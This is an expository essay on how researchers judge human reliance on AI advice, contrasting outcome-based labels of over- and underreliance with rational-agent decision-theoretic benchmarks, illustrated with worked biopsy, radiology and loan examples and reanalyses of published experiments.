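# Limits of rational-agent standards for judging AI explanations and reliance on AI

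## What is being judged, and the standards in use

AI systems now advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves. A program estimates a defendant's risk of re-arrest, and a judge decides about release. A model scores a loan application, and a loan officer accepts or refuses it. Another model flags a scan, and a doctor decides whether to take a tissue sample. Researchers call this AI-advised decision making. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe how the AI first makes a recommendation about a single case, possibly with an explanation, and a person then makes the final decision based on the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. In this literature, an explanation is information that accompanies an AI's output and bears on how or why the AI produced it, such as a heat map over an image, a few similar past cases, or a written rationale.

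The usual reasons for pairing a person with an AI are that it keeps a human in control and that it might achieve complementary performance, where the two together do better than either does alone. But Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that in many studies the pair did worse than the AI alone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a large meta-analysis in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

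Findings like these might lead researchers to conclude that the explanations were poor, that people used good explanations badly, or that people followed the AI too much or too little. Each of these judgments presupposes a standard, and researchers do not all use the same one.

### The explanation and the person's reliance

Suppose a hospital adds heat maps to its scan-reading software and the doctors' decisions do not improve. The heat maps may have contained nothing that could help with the decision, or they may have contained something useful that the doctors missed or already knew. Researchers who record only the final decisions cannot tell which of these happened, so it helps to judge the explanation and the person's behaviour separately.

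Researchers have judged explanations in many ways that don't involve a decision, such as whether an explanation is faithful to the model's inner workings, whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly, whether users say they understand it, and whether users can predict the model's next output. Guo, Ustun and Hullman regard these measures as proxies, only weakly tied to what people want explanations for. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it can improve decisions. They then separate the improvement an ideal user could get from the case information, the part of that improvement people don't already get unaided, and the change when real people receive the explanation. In the hospital, a large possible improvement with no actual change would suggest a problem in how doctors use the display. If even an ideal user had little to gain, there was little reason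 to expect the heat maps to help much.

Reliance is something a person does. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and the two can come apart: as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out, a person may distrust a system and still have to depend on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Say a radiologist and an AI disagree on 40 scans out of 200, and she ends up submitting the AI's answer on 30 of them. Her reliance level is 75%. The other 160 scans do not count, because when both gave the same answer nobody can tell whose answer she followed. (Measuring reliance this way requires a record of what she thought before she saw the AI's output, which is why many experiments ask for an answer twice.)

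A reliance level of 75% might be too low if the AI is excellent or far too high if it is poor. To judge which, a researcher has to specify what the person was deciding and what was at stake.

### What makes up a decision problem

Statistical decision theory offers a standard way to spell this out. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend it to anyone who wants to evaluate human decisions and not merely describe them. A decision problem has these parts:

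- a set of possible actions, such as ordering a biopsy or not ordering one;
- a state of the world that is uncertain at the time, such as whether the patient has the disease;
- a prior, meaning the probability of each state before anyone looks at the case;
- signals, meaning any information that bears on the state (the patient's symptoms, the AI's output, the explanation), together with how often each signal occurs in each state;
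- a payoff for each action in each state, which researchers also call a scoring rule.

A rational-agent standard applies only to tasks where some fact determines, at least in principle, how well the person chose. Hullman and her co-authors examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions and set aside seven that had no such fact, including studies of how fair a system seemed to people and how much they liked its music or film recommendations.

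### A worked example: the flagged patient

Take a disease that 10% of patients have. An AI reads each patient's scan and either flags it or clears it. It flags 90% of the patients who have the disease and clears 90% of those who do not. The doctor sees the flag and must decide about a biopsy. To keep things simple, assume for now that she has no other information. In a group of 1,000 patients, the numbers come out like this:

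| | Disease | No disease | Total | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| Cleared | 10 | 810 | 820 | about 1.2% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A flag raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. Many people expect a figure nearer 90%, since the AI is right about 90% of patients. But healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces as many false flags as there are true ones. The general formula for this kind of revision is Bayes's rule:

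$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{disease})\,P(\text{disease})}{P(\text{flag})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the share of all patients who are both sick and flagged, and the denominator is the share who are flagged, sick or not.

Whether 50% is enough to justify a biopsy is a further matter, and no amount of data about the AI will settle it. It depends on the payoffs. Write $B$ for the benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease, compared with not acting, and $H$ for the harm of acting on a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is $p$, acting is better on average when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$. Rearranged, this gives a threshold:

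$$p > \frac{H}{B+H} = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) trace this formula to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who devised it for treatment decisions. The same reasoning applies to biopsies, and it can also be used to infer the payoffs behind a person's threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Her threshold is 10%, or odds of one to nine, so she treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

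In this example, an unnecessary biopsy counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 4, which puts the threshold for ordering a biopsy at 20%. For a flagged patient, the average loss is 0.5 with a biopsy and 2 without one, so the doctor should order it. For a cleared patient, the average loss is almost 1 with a biopsy and about 0.05 without one, so she should not. Without the AI, every patient would have a 10% chance of disease, which is below the threshold, and she should biopsy nobody. The AI's output therefore changes the right decision for 180 patients in 1,000.

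Accuracy alone would not distinguish the AI from a doctor who biopsies nobody. Both are right about 900 patients in 1,000, but the doctor misses all 100 sick patients, while the AI misses ten.

The 20% threshold is an assumption that doctors would dispute. Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy, but *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its own prostate cancer model at thresholds from 20% to 30%. Guo, Ustun and Hullman use illustrative biopsy payoffs that put the threshold at 50%. The flagged patient would then be exactly at the threshold, and both decisions would be equally good.

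### Three standards for the same decision

Now suppose the doctor orders the biopsy for a flagged patient who turns out to be healthy. Did she rely on the AI too much?

One answer is to judge reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. A person relies appropriately if she follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Following incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. By this common standard, outcome-graded reliance, the doctor overrelied. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and sorted them into three schools of measurement. The schools differ in how much weight they give the person's own first answer, but all of them grade by correctness.

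Another answer is to compare the decision with what an ideal agent would have done with the same information. This agent knows the joint probabilities of signals and states, updates by Bayes's rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average score is the rational-agent benchmark. She would also have ordered the biopsy, because 50% is above 20%, so by this standard the doctor did nothing wrong. Fok and Weld's closely related test, strategy-graded reliance, is whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time.

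The last answer is based on what a person with limited time and attention could reasonably do. If an hour with the patient's old records would have shown that the flag came from a harmless scar, an ideal agent with those records in front of her would absorb them without time or effort and skip the biopsy. But a doctor with a full waiting room may have had good reason not to open them. This idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a notion of rationality that fits the information and computing power that living creatures have. Leonard Savage, whose axioms support much of the theory of the ideal agent, also saw the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes his example of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the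 prize.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about who is at fault if they use different standards. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) use a simple model to show that a fully informed and perfectly rational person may accept the AI's answer to save the effort of working the case out herself, even when her own answer would more probably be correct. They still call this overreliance. A reader who thinks effort should count could call the same behaviour sensible, and no experiment would settle the disagreement, because it is about what "overreliance" should mean.

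Outcome-graded reliance and the ideal-agent standard cause the most confusion. Fok and Weld describe outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance as "commonly conflated", which is easy to do because both camps write of "appropriate reliance" and "overreliance". The word "ideal" can also mislead, because an ideal agent still gets some cases wrong. In the example, she follows the AI every time, and so orders 90 unnecessary biopsies and misses ten sick patients. Outcome grading would count all 100 errors as overreliance, although nobody with her information could have done better on average.

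Advocates of the rational-agent standard reject those outcome labels. Fok and Weld object that nobody can know before the outcome whether reliance was "appropriate" in that sense, and Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the usual definition lacks a statistical basis and leads to contradictions. So the fair complaint that researchers blame people for bad luck counts against outcome labels but not against the rational-agent standard, which faces other objections.

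### What people do and what they should do

Many of those objections start from the observation that real people do not reason like the ideal agent. Whether this counts against the standard depends on whether the standard is a descriptive or a normative claim. A descriptive claim is about what people do, while a normative claim sets the standard for judging what they do. "Doctors biopsy 60% of flagged patients" is descriptive, and a survey could confirm it. "Given these payoffs, doctors should biopsy every flagged patient" is normative, so the survey would not refute it.

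The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Peano's axioms fix what counts as a correct sum of whole numbers. They do not describe how children add, and they are unsuitable for teaching six-year-olds, but a child who writes that 7 plus 5 is 13 has still made a mistake. The entry adds a third category, the prescriptive, for advice that takes into account both the standard and the abilities of the person trying to meet it. A good arithmetic lesson is prescriptive in this sense, and so is a training course that teaches doctors when to overrule an AI.

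Hullman and colleagues say that one common misunderstanding of their approach is that it expects people to behave rationally, or nearly so. They use the ideal agent as a benchmark to measure how far behaviour departs from it and to find where the loss arises. They also allow for research that needs no such benchmark. For example, an experimenter who randomly gives some participants an AI and finds that they answer more accurately than the others can report that the AI caused the improvement. But claiming that the participants without the AI decided badly requires a standard that they could in principle have met.

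Descriptive facts can still bear on a normative verdict indirectly, by showing that the analyst has written down the wrong decision problem. The threshold formula is an example. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians have not used it widely because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. This gap may arise partly because people often violate expected utility theory. But these researchers also suspect that analysts have applied the formula to situations it does not fit, and have left out how much a particular patient minds the harms of treatment compared with the harms of the disease. Where that is so, the doctors' behaviour is evidence about the payoffs, and the analyst should correct the model.

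## The case for comparing people with an ideal rational agent

Much of the defence of the rational-agent standard starts from the point that an analyst can correct a mistaken payoff only if someone has written it down. Anyone who calls a decision bad has some idea of what a good one would have been, and the defenders want that idea stated explicitly so that others can dispute it.

### Every evaluation assumes a decision problem

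In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) objects to critics who reject decision theory because nobody can agree on the payoffs, but who still judge whether people decided well or badly. She thinks these critics also assume a decision problem, without stating it. If a situation really has no ground truth, in her view, nobody should evaluate decisions in it.

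Suppose a researcher reports that doctors with an AI got 85% of cases right and doctors without it got 80%, and concludes that the first group decided better. She is using a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, whichever way the mistake goes. Under that rule, a doctor in the flagged-patient example who biopsies nobody scores as well as the AI. The researcher may have good reasons to treat both errors alike, but readers can't assess them if she never noticed that she was making a choice.

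In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) give two conditions under which an experiment contains a decision problem, whether or not its designers had one in mind. Participants must face some uncertainty about the state, and the researchers must be able to score everyone's decisions by the same rule.

In an earlier version of their paper, Hullman and colleagues imagine a study that shows what can go wrong when nobody writes the problem down. Participants see one of three displays of election forecasts and choose, for each election, whether to vote for their candidate. They earn $0.25 whenever that candidate wins a simulated election. The study's researchers find that an animated display makes people's choices most sensitive to how close the race is, and conclude that it leads to better voting decisions. But the simulation ignores the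 participant's vote, and voting costs nothing. Every choice therefore earns the same amount, so no display could have led to better decisions than another. If the researchers added a cost for voting and explained how the simulation worked, the best choice would be never to vote, which is not the behaviour they meant to encourage.

The need for a standard does not by itself justify choosing an ideal Bayesian agent, since a hospital could also compare its doctors with its best doctor or with a checklist. Defenders also favor the ideal agent because her average score is an upper bound on what anyone with the same information can expect to achieve, whatever method they use. A comparison with the best doctor cannot reveal what that doctor also misses. Hullman and her co-authors add that a researcher who prefers another standard should justify it as rigorously, for example by deriving it from assumptions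 that readers can interpret.

An upper bound also helps us interpret a score. A participant who gets 72% of cases right is 28 points below a perfect score, but only 8 points below the best achievable score if an ideal agent could get 80% right from the same information.

Researchers can use the method without knowing the true payoffs. Hullman recommends trying several plausible payoff functions and comparing the results. If an explanation helps under all of them, the disagreement about payoffs doesn't matter for that explanation. If the verdict changes, researchers at least know that it depends on which payoff function they choose.

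### Measuring reliance by what it costs

In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues apply this approach to reliance on AI. They treat every task as a choice between a human's answer and an AI's, made by a decision-maker who sees both. The human and the decision-maker can be the same person, as when a radiologist records her own reading, looks at the AI's and then submits a final answer.

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. A radiologist and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans. A right final answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. The two agree on 600 scans and are right about 495 of these. On the other 400 exactly one of them is right, and features of the scan give some indication of which:

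| Scans on which they disagree | Number | AI right | Radiologist right | Times the radiologist follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint spots | 150 | 130 | 20 | 105 |
| Neither feature | 100 | 45 | 55 | 80 |
| Scar tissue | 150 | 30 | 120 | 65 |
| All | 400 | 205 | 195 | 250 |

With $a$ for her final answer, $y^{AI}$ for the AI's answer and $y^{H}$ for her own first answer, her reliance level $\gamma$ is

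$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}] = \frac{250}{400} = 62.5\%$$

The rational baseline is the score of an ideal agent who knows how good each source is overall but cannot look at individual cases. All she can do is pick the better source and stay with it. With $S$ for the scoring rule and $y$ for the truth,

$$R_\varnothing = \max\{\,E[S(y^{H}, y)],\; E[S(y^{AI}, y)]\,\}$$

The radiologist alone gets 495 + 195 = 690 scans right and the AI alone gets 495 + 205 = 700, so the baseline is 0.70. A human-AI pair has to beat this to achieve complementary performance.

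For the rational benchmark, $R$, the ideal agent also sees each case $x$ and both answers, and picks whichever source is more likely to be right in cases of that kind:

$$R = \max_{c(\cdot)} E\big[S(y^{c(v)}, y)\big], \qquad v = (x, y^{H}, y^{AI})$$

Here $c(v)$ is the source she chooses after seeing the signal $v$. (Guo and colleagues leave the explanation out of the signal because it adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the case and the AI's answer.) She follows the AI on the scans with faint spots and the radiologist on all the others, and gets 495 + 130 + 55 + 120 = 800 right, so the benchmark is 0.80. The difference between benchmark and baseline, $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing = 0.10$, is the most that combining the two sources can add.

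The ideal agent follows the AI in 150 of the 400 disagreements, or 37.5%. Guo and colleagues call this the appropriate reliance level. They define overreliance as reliance above this level and underreliance as reliance below it. By this definition, the radiologist overrelies by a wide margin.

To find out how much the radiologist's overreliance lowers her score, they calculate another benchmark, $R^{m}(\gamma)$, the best score possible at a given reliance level. The ideal agent must accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the radiologist did, but may choose on which scans. The agent ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be than the human's, and accepts the AI's answer on the top 250. These cover all the scans with faint spots and all those with neither feature. The agent gets 495 + 130 + 45 + 120 = 790 right, so this restricted benchmark is 0.79.

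The radiologist herself scores lower. Within each kind of scan she can't tell when the AI is right, so she gets 97, 47 and 81 of the disagreements right in the three rows of the table. With the 495 she and the AI both got right, that makes 720, and her observed score $B$ is 0.72. The framework then divides her shortfall into two losses, each a share of the possible gain:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^{m}}{\Delta} = \frac{0.80 - 0.79}{0.10} = 10\%$$

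$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^{m} - B}{\Delta} = \frac{0.79 - 0.72}{0.10} = 70\%$$

The remaining 20% is the part of the gain that she did achieve, by scoring 0.72 where the baseline was 0.70.

Her reliance level was far from the appropriate one, but this lost her few points, because 100 extra acceptances could have gone to scans on which the AI was nearly as good as she was. She lost many more points by rejecting the AI's answer on 45 scans with faint spots, where it was usually right, and accepting it on 65 with scar tissue, where it was usually wrong. Guo and colleagues measure reliance in points for this reason. They give the extreme case in which neither the human nor the AI has any information about the answer. Every reliance level then gives the same score, so a researcher who looked only at the distance from the ideal level would report a fault that had no effect on the score.

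The names of the two losses can be misleading, though. Imagine another radiologist who accepts every AI answer without thinking. She scores 0.70, which is also the best possible score at a reliance level of 100%. The formulas give her a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss, although she made no attempt to tell the cases apart. If her hospital coached her to reduce her reliance to the "appropriate" 37.5% and she chose the cases at random, her score would fall slightly, to about 0.69. That level is appropriate only for someone who can sort cases as the ideal agent does. Guo and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they write that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

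### Three older experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments from 2019 and 2021. AI models have improved a lot since then, so the reanalyses are more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about how people work with AI now.

In the oldest study, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some participants had no help from an AI, while others saw its answer, either alone or with a heat map, examples or a statement of its accuracy. Lai and Tan concluded that people performed better, and accepted more of the AI's answers, when it gave them more information. The reanalysis covers the five conditions that showed the AI's answer. In all five, participants scored below the rational baseline, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. The benchmark was only marginally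 above the baseline, because the human answers added little to the AI's. No explanation could therefore have produced much complementary performance, and Guo and colleagues judge the design poorly suited to studying it. A researcher could discover this before the main study by collecting some unaided human answers in a pilot.

The reanalysis also compared people who saw a heat map with people who saw the AI's accuracy. The accuracy group did better, with a similar reliance loss but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that people learned something from the accuracy figure, but not from the heat map, about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. This is a guess, and a slightly puzzling one, since the figure is the same for every review and cannot by itself identify the reviews on which the AI is weak. It might still help a participant who compares it with her own confidence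 in each case.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem of a dominant AI by using one about as accurate as their participants. In the part of the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They saw the AI's answer with no explanation, with an explanation of its top answer, with explanations of its top two answers, or with a display that switched between explaining one answer and explaining two. Bansal's team found complementary performance in every condition and no detectable benefit from explanations. They suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much, because participants with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

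The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the ideal agent would have, but this overreliance lowered their scores very little. The restricted benchmark was close to the full benchmark in every condition, while participants scored far below both and achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Most of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A designer who heard only that people overrelied might try to lower their trust in the AI overall, which would not have fixed the main problem. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right. Common techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, describe how the model reached its answer, but the user still has to work out whether to believe it.

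In the remaining experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants read profiles of defendants and estimated the risk of re-arrest, both as a probability and as a yes-or-no prediction. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but the reanalysis found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them see when to rely on the AI. The reanalysis also scored both kinds of answer on the same scale and found that people did better with probabilities than with yes-or-no predictions.

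All three reanalyses depend on an estimate of the benchmark, which is hard to calculate when no two cases are alike. Each hotel review has its own text, so the data cannot show how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like it. If the calculation treats every review as a separate kind of case, the simulated agent in effect has the answers, and the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues used this higher estimate for their main results. As a check, they also grouped similar cases, which discards information and gives a lower estimate. Their conclusions held with both estimates, including the finding that Bansal's participants lost most through poor discrimination.

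### Where in the reasoning the loss arises

A large discrimination loss shows that people followed the AI in the wrong cases, but the figure alone gives no reason. Hullman and colleagues offer a finer breakdown that follows the ideal agent's reasoning step by step. Return to the flagged patient from the earlier example, who has a 50% chance of disease when the threshold for a biopsy is 20%. A doctor who orders no biopsy for such patients loses an average of 1.5 points on each. She could have gone wrong at any of four steps:

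- Prior loss: she starts from the wrong probability. If she thinks that 1% of patients have the disease when the true figure is 10%, a flag correctly raises her estimate to only about 8%.
- Receiver loss: she fails to get the information out of the display, perhaps because she overlooks the flag or misunderstands the symbol.
- Updating loss: she knows the 10% figure and sees the flag, but revises her estimate too little, to 15%.
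- Optimization loss: she correctly arrives at 50% and still makes the wrong choice, because she is tired, clicks the wrong button or fails to work out which action the payoffs favour.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four. A participant who thinks her job is to guess what the AI will say may go wrong at every step.

The breakdown is useful because each kind of loss has a different remedy. Telling doctors how common the disease is should reduce prior loss, but it will not help a doctor who cannot read the display. The breakdown also shows that a large error in belief may not lower a doctor's score. A doctor who puts the flagged patient's chance of disease at 90% makes a serious mistake in updating but still orders the biopsy and loses no points. With a threshold of 60%, the same mistake would lead to unnecessary biopsies. To find such errors, researchers need to ask for people's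 probabilities as well as their decisions. Hullman and colleagues recommend paying people for these probabilities according to a proper scoring rule, under which nobody can expect to earn more by reporting a probability they do not believe.

So far this breakdown describes possible errors more than it measures them. Hullman and her co-authors leave open under what conditions an experiment can estimate each loss separately. The breakdown also applies only where participants had enough information to find the best answer. Of the 39 studies the researchers audited, just 10 gave participants that much information in at least one condition.

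### What the 2024 framework assumes

The reliance framework assumes that people form their own answer and consult the AI before they decide. Researchers need the unaided answer to measure reliance, but Hullman and colleagues point out that it also reflects some of what the person knows and the researcher does not, so the ideal agent can use that knowledge too. If a radiologist's readings are unusually good for patients she has met, the benchmark can account for this even if the researcher doesn't know why.

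But asking people to answer before they see the AI's output may change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. In the reanalysis of Fogliato's experiment, people who answered first had lower reliance loss than those who didn't. A study that always asks first may therefore make reliance look better than it would be in a clinic where the AI's output appears straight away.

That comparison has its own weakness, because the group that saw the recommendation together with the profile never gave an unaided answer. In their formal description of the experiment, Guo and colleagues treat the human answer as a draw from the distribution of human answers to the same profile. The difference between the groups therefore depends partly on how well such a draw substitutes for this group's missing answers.

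The framework also allows the decision-maker only two options, the human's answer and the AI's. In a yes-or-no task, these cover both possible answers when they differ, but when they agree, the ideal agent must accept the shared answer even if the case suggests it is wrong. In the radiology example, this prevents her from correcting the answers on 105 scans. On a multiple-choice test, a person who sees the AI's answer might think again and choose a third option, which the ideal agent cannot do.

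The restriction causes more trouble when the answers are probabilities. Suppose the human estimates a 40% risk of re-arrest, the AI estimates 80%, and the true risk is 60%. Guo and colleagues score a probability by subtracting its squared error from 1. Either estimate gets 0.72 on average, while a person who averages the two and answers 60% gets 0.76. That person outscores an ideal agent who can only choose between the two estimates, so the benchmark is no longer an upper bound. Guo and colleagues list continuous answers as a limitation and leave the extension to later work. For this reason, their result for Fogliato's probability task deserves less confidence than their results for yes-or-no answers.

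*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adopts the rational-agent benchmark to estimate how much a human and a model could gain by working together. It notes that the estimate requires independent human and AI decisions on a representative set of cases. These data may be hard to get outside the laboratory. For example, a court that shows judges the risk score from the start has no record of what they would have decided without it.

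### Uses of the approach in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved from measuring losses towards finding the information that people fail to use. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, drop the restriction to two answers. They ask how much an ideal agent could gain from a signal $V$ if she already had a person's decisions $D$:

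$$\text{complementary value of } V = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

The comparison assumes that any information people use should eventually show up in their decisions. If a signal improves the score of an ideal agent who already knows those decisions, people have left some of the signal's value unused. An improvement near zero means either that the signal has little to do with the outcome or that people already exploit it.

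This measure can guide the choice of an AI model as well as the design of an explanation. An AI that is highly accurate on cases people already get right may help them less than a weaker one that provides information they lack. In an online experiment, participants improved more on their unaided performance when they worked with a model that had more complementary information. The researchers also built a version of SHAP that shows how each feature affects the complementary value of a prediction. Participants who saw it alongside ordinary SHAP improved more than those who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation. These results give the rational-agent approach some practical support, since a calculation about an ideal agent led to a display that helped real people. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses complementary information as a training objective for language models, so that they identify useful signals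 in text that decision-makers have not used.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model that similarly splits the effect of AI assistance into the value that the AI's information adds to what the person already knows and a penalty for using that information badly. Assistance makes decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the added value. The mistake the paper studies is correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's output as independent evidence when it draws on the same facts as one's own judgment. Suppose a blood test raises a doctor's estimate from 10% to 50%, and an AI that has read only the same test then flags the patient. The right estimate is still 50%, but a doctor who counts the flag as new evidence of equal strength will arrive at 90%.

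In their model, the harm from this mistake depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, even people who make the mistake benefit from the AI. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a more capable one helps. With high overlap, the person does better alone until the AI is good enough to decide by itself. Researchers who looked only at how informative the AI is would miss this harm, because an ideal agent can never lose by receiving more information.

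Some recent experiments do not collect the data that the 2024 framework needs. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1's advice was right for 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. Participants who saw everything followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They also overruled less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%), although the evidence for this difference is weaker. They followed the AI more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. Bansal's participants also had trouble telling which answers to follow.

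In this experiment, however, following the AI more often raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was usually right. Accuracy was still below the 75% that participants would have reached by accepting all the advice. Nobody can calculate a reliance level or a discrimination loss for this experiment, because participants saw the advice together with each listing, without first giving their own answer. Mishra and colleagues instead sorted every decision by whether the AI's advice was correct.

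## Labelling reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right

A researcher can label reliance by outcome using only the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, without estimating a prior or working out what an ideal agent would have done. Two teams with the same data will assign the same labels.

The labels are also roughly accurate when the evidence in front of the person is enough to settle the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) showed 308 people answers to factual questions from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered "yes", but the explanation below gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Anyone who read those figures could see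 the share was about half, so it seems fair to say that a participant who still submitted "yes" relied on Theta too much.

Only three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this, which could have alerted participants to the error. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. They made Theta wrong half the time without telling participants. They counted agreement with a wrong answer as overreliance, which occurred in 78.2% of cases when Theta gave only an answer and 82.8% when it added an explanation.

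Some of this agreement was probably not reliance. When Theta gave a bare answer, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%). We would expect this if many of them already believed the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so nobody can separate the people Theta misled from those who would have been wrong anyway.

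### Comparing the first answer, the advice and the final answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, designed a measure to deal with this problem. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The researchers leave out every case in which the first answer matched the advice, as Guo and colleagues do for the reliance level. They also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a person abandons an answer she shared with the AI. In a yes-or-no task, that leaves four possibilities:

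| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

They summarise these in two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of helpful advice that the person took, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of harmful advice that she resisted:

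$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, ten used this measure and ten used the simpler labels, which do not depend on the first answer. The remaining two used a scheme that records whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Thirteen of the 22 reported a rate of overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same four labels to people who neglect base rates, meaning how common each answer is to begin with.

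These counts do not show how common outcome labels are in all research on AI advice, because Raees and Papangelis kept only studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance. The vocabulary is also confusing, because dropping a wrong answer for correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in the simple scheme but "beneficial over-reliance" in the scheme based on the AI's influence.

### When nothing shows which advice is wrong

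Fok and Weld object that outcome labels come too late. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the patient then had an unlucky result. A researcher with an answer key may not mind waiting for the outcome, but the person making the decision can't wait, so she can't follow the rule "accept the advice when it is right" unless she has some way to tell when it is right.

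They also object that identical cases can get opposite labels. Suppose two loan applications have identical features and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. An officer who accepted the advice both times relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although she had no way to tell the applications apart. If she had rejected the advice both times, she would have underrelied once, so she gets one bad label whenever she treats the two applications alike.

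In one of their examples, a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should take the AI's. But when the AI is wrong, grading by outcome counts her decision as overreliance.

To count such labels in a less extreme example, suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a person working alone is right in 60. Their errors are independent, and nothing about a case shows whether the AI's advice is wrong.

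| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Person wrong at first | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person and the AI disagree on 42 cases, and the AI is right on 36 of these, so the odds favour the AI six to one whenever they disagree. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gets 90 cases right but means accepting all ten of its errors. Under the simple labels, all ten are cases of overreliance, the highest number possible. Under Schemmer's measure, only six are, because the person was already wrong in the other four. The person's RAIR is 100% and their RSR is 0%.

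A colleague who never follows the AI gets 60 cases right. Her RSR is 100%, and by Schemmer's measure she never overrelies. The simple labels would still count four cases of overreliance, where her own wrong answer happened to match the AI's. A hospital that wanted to eliminate overreliance would therefore come closest to its goal with staff who ignored the AI, but it would lose 30 correct answers in every 100.

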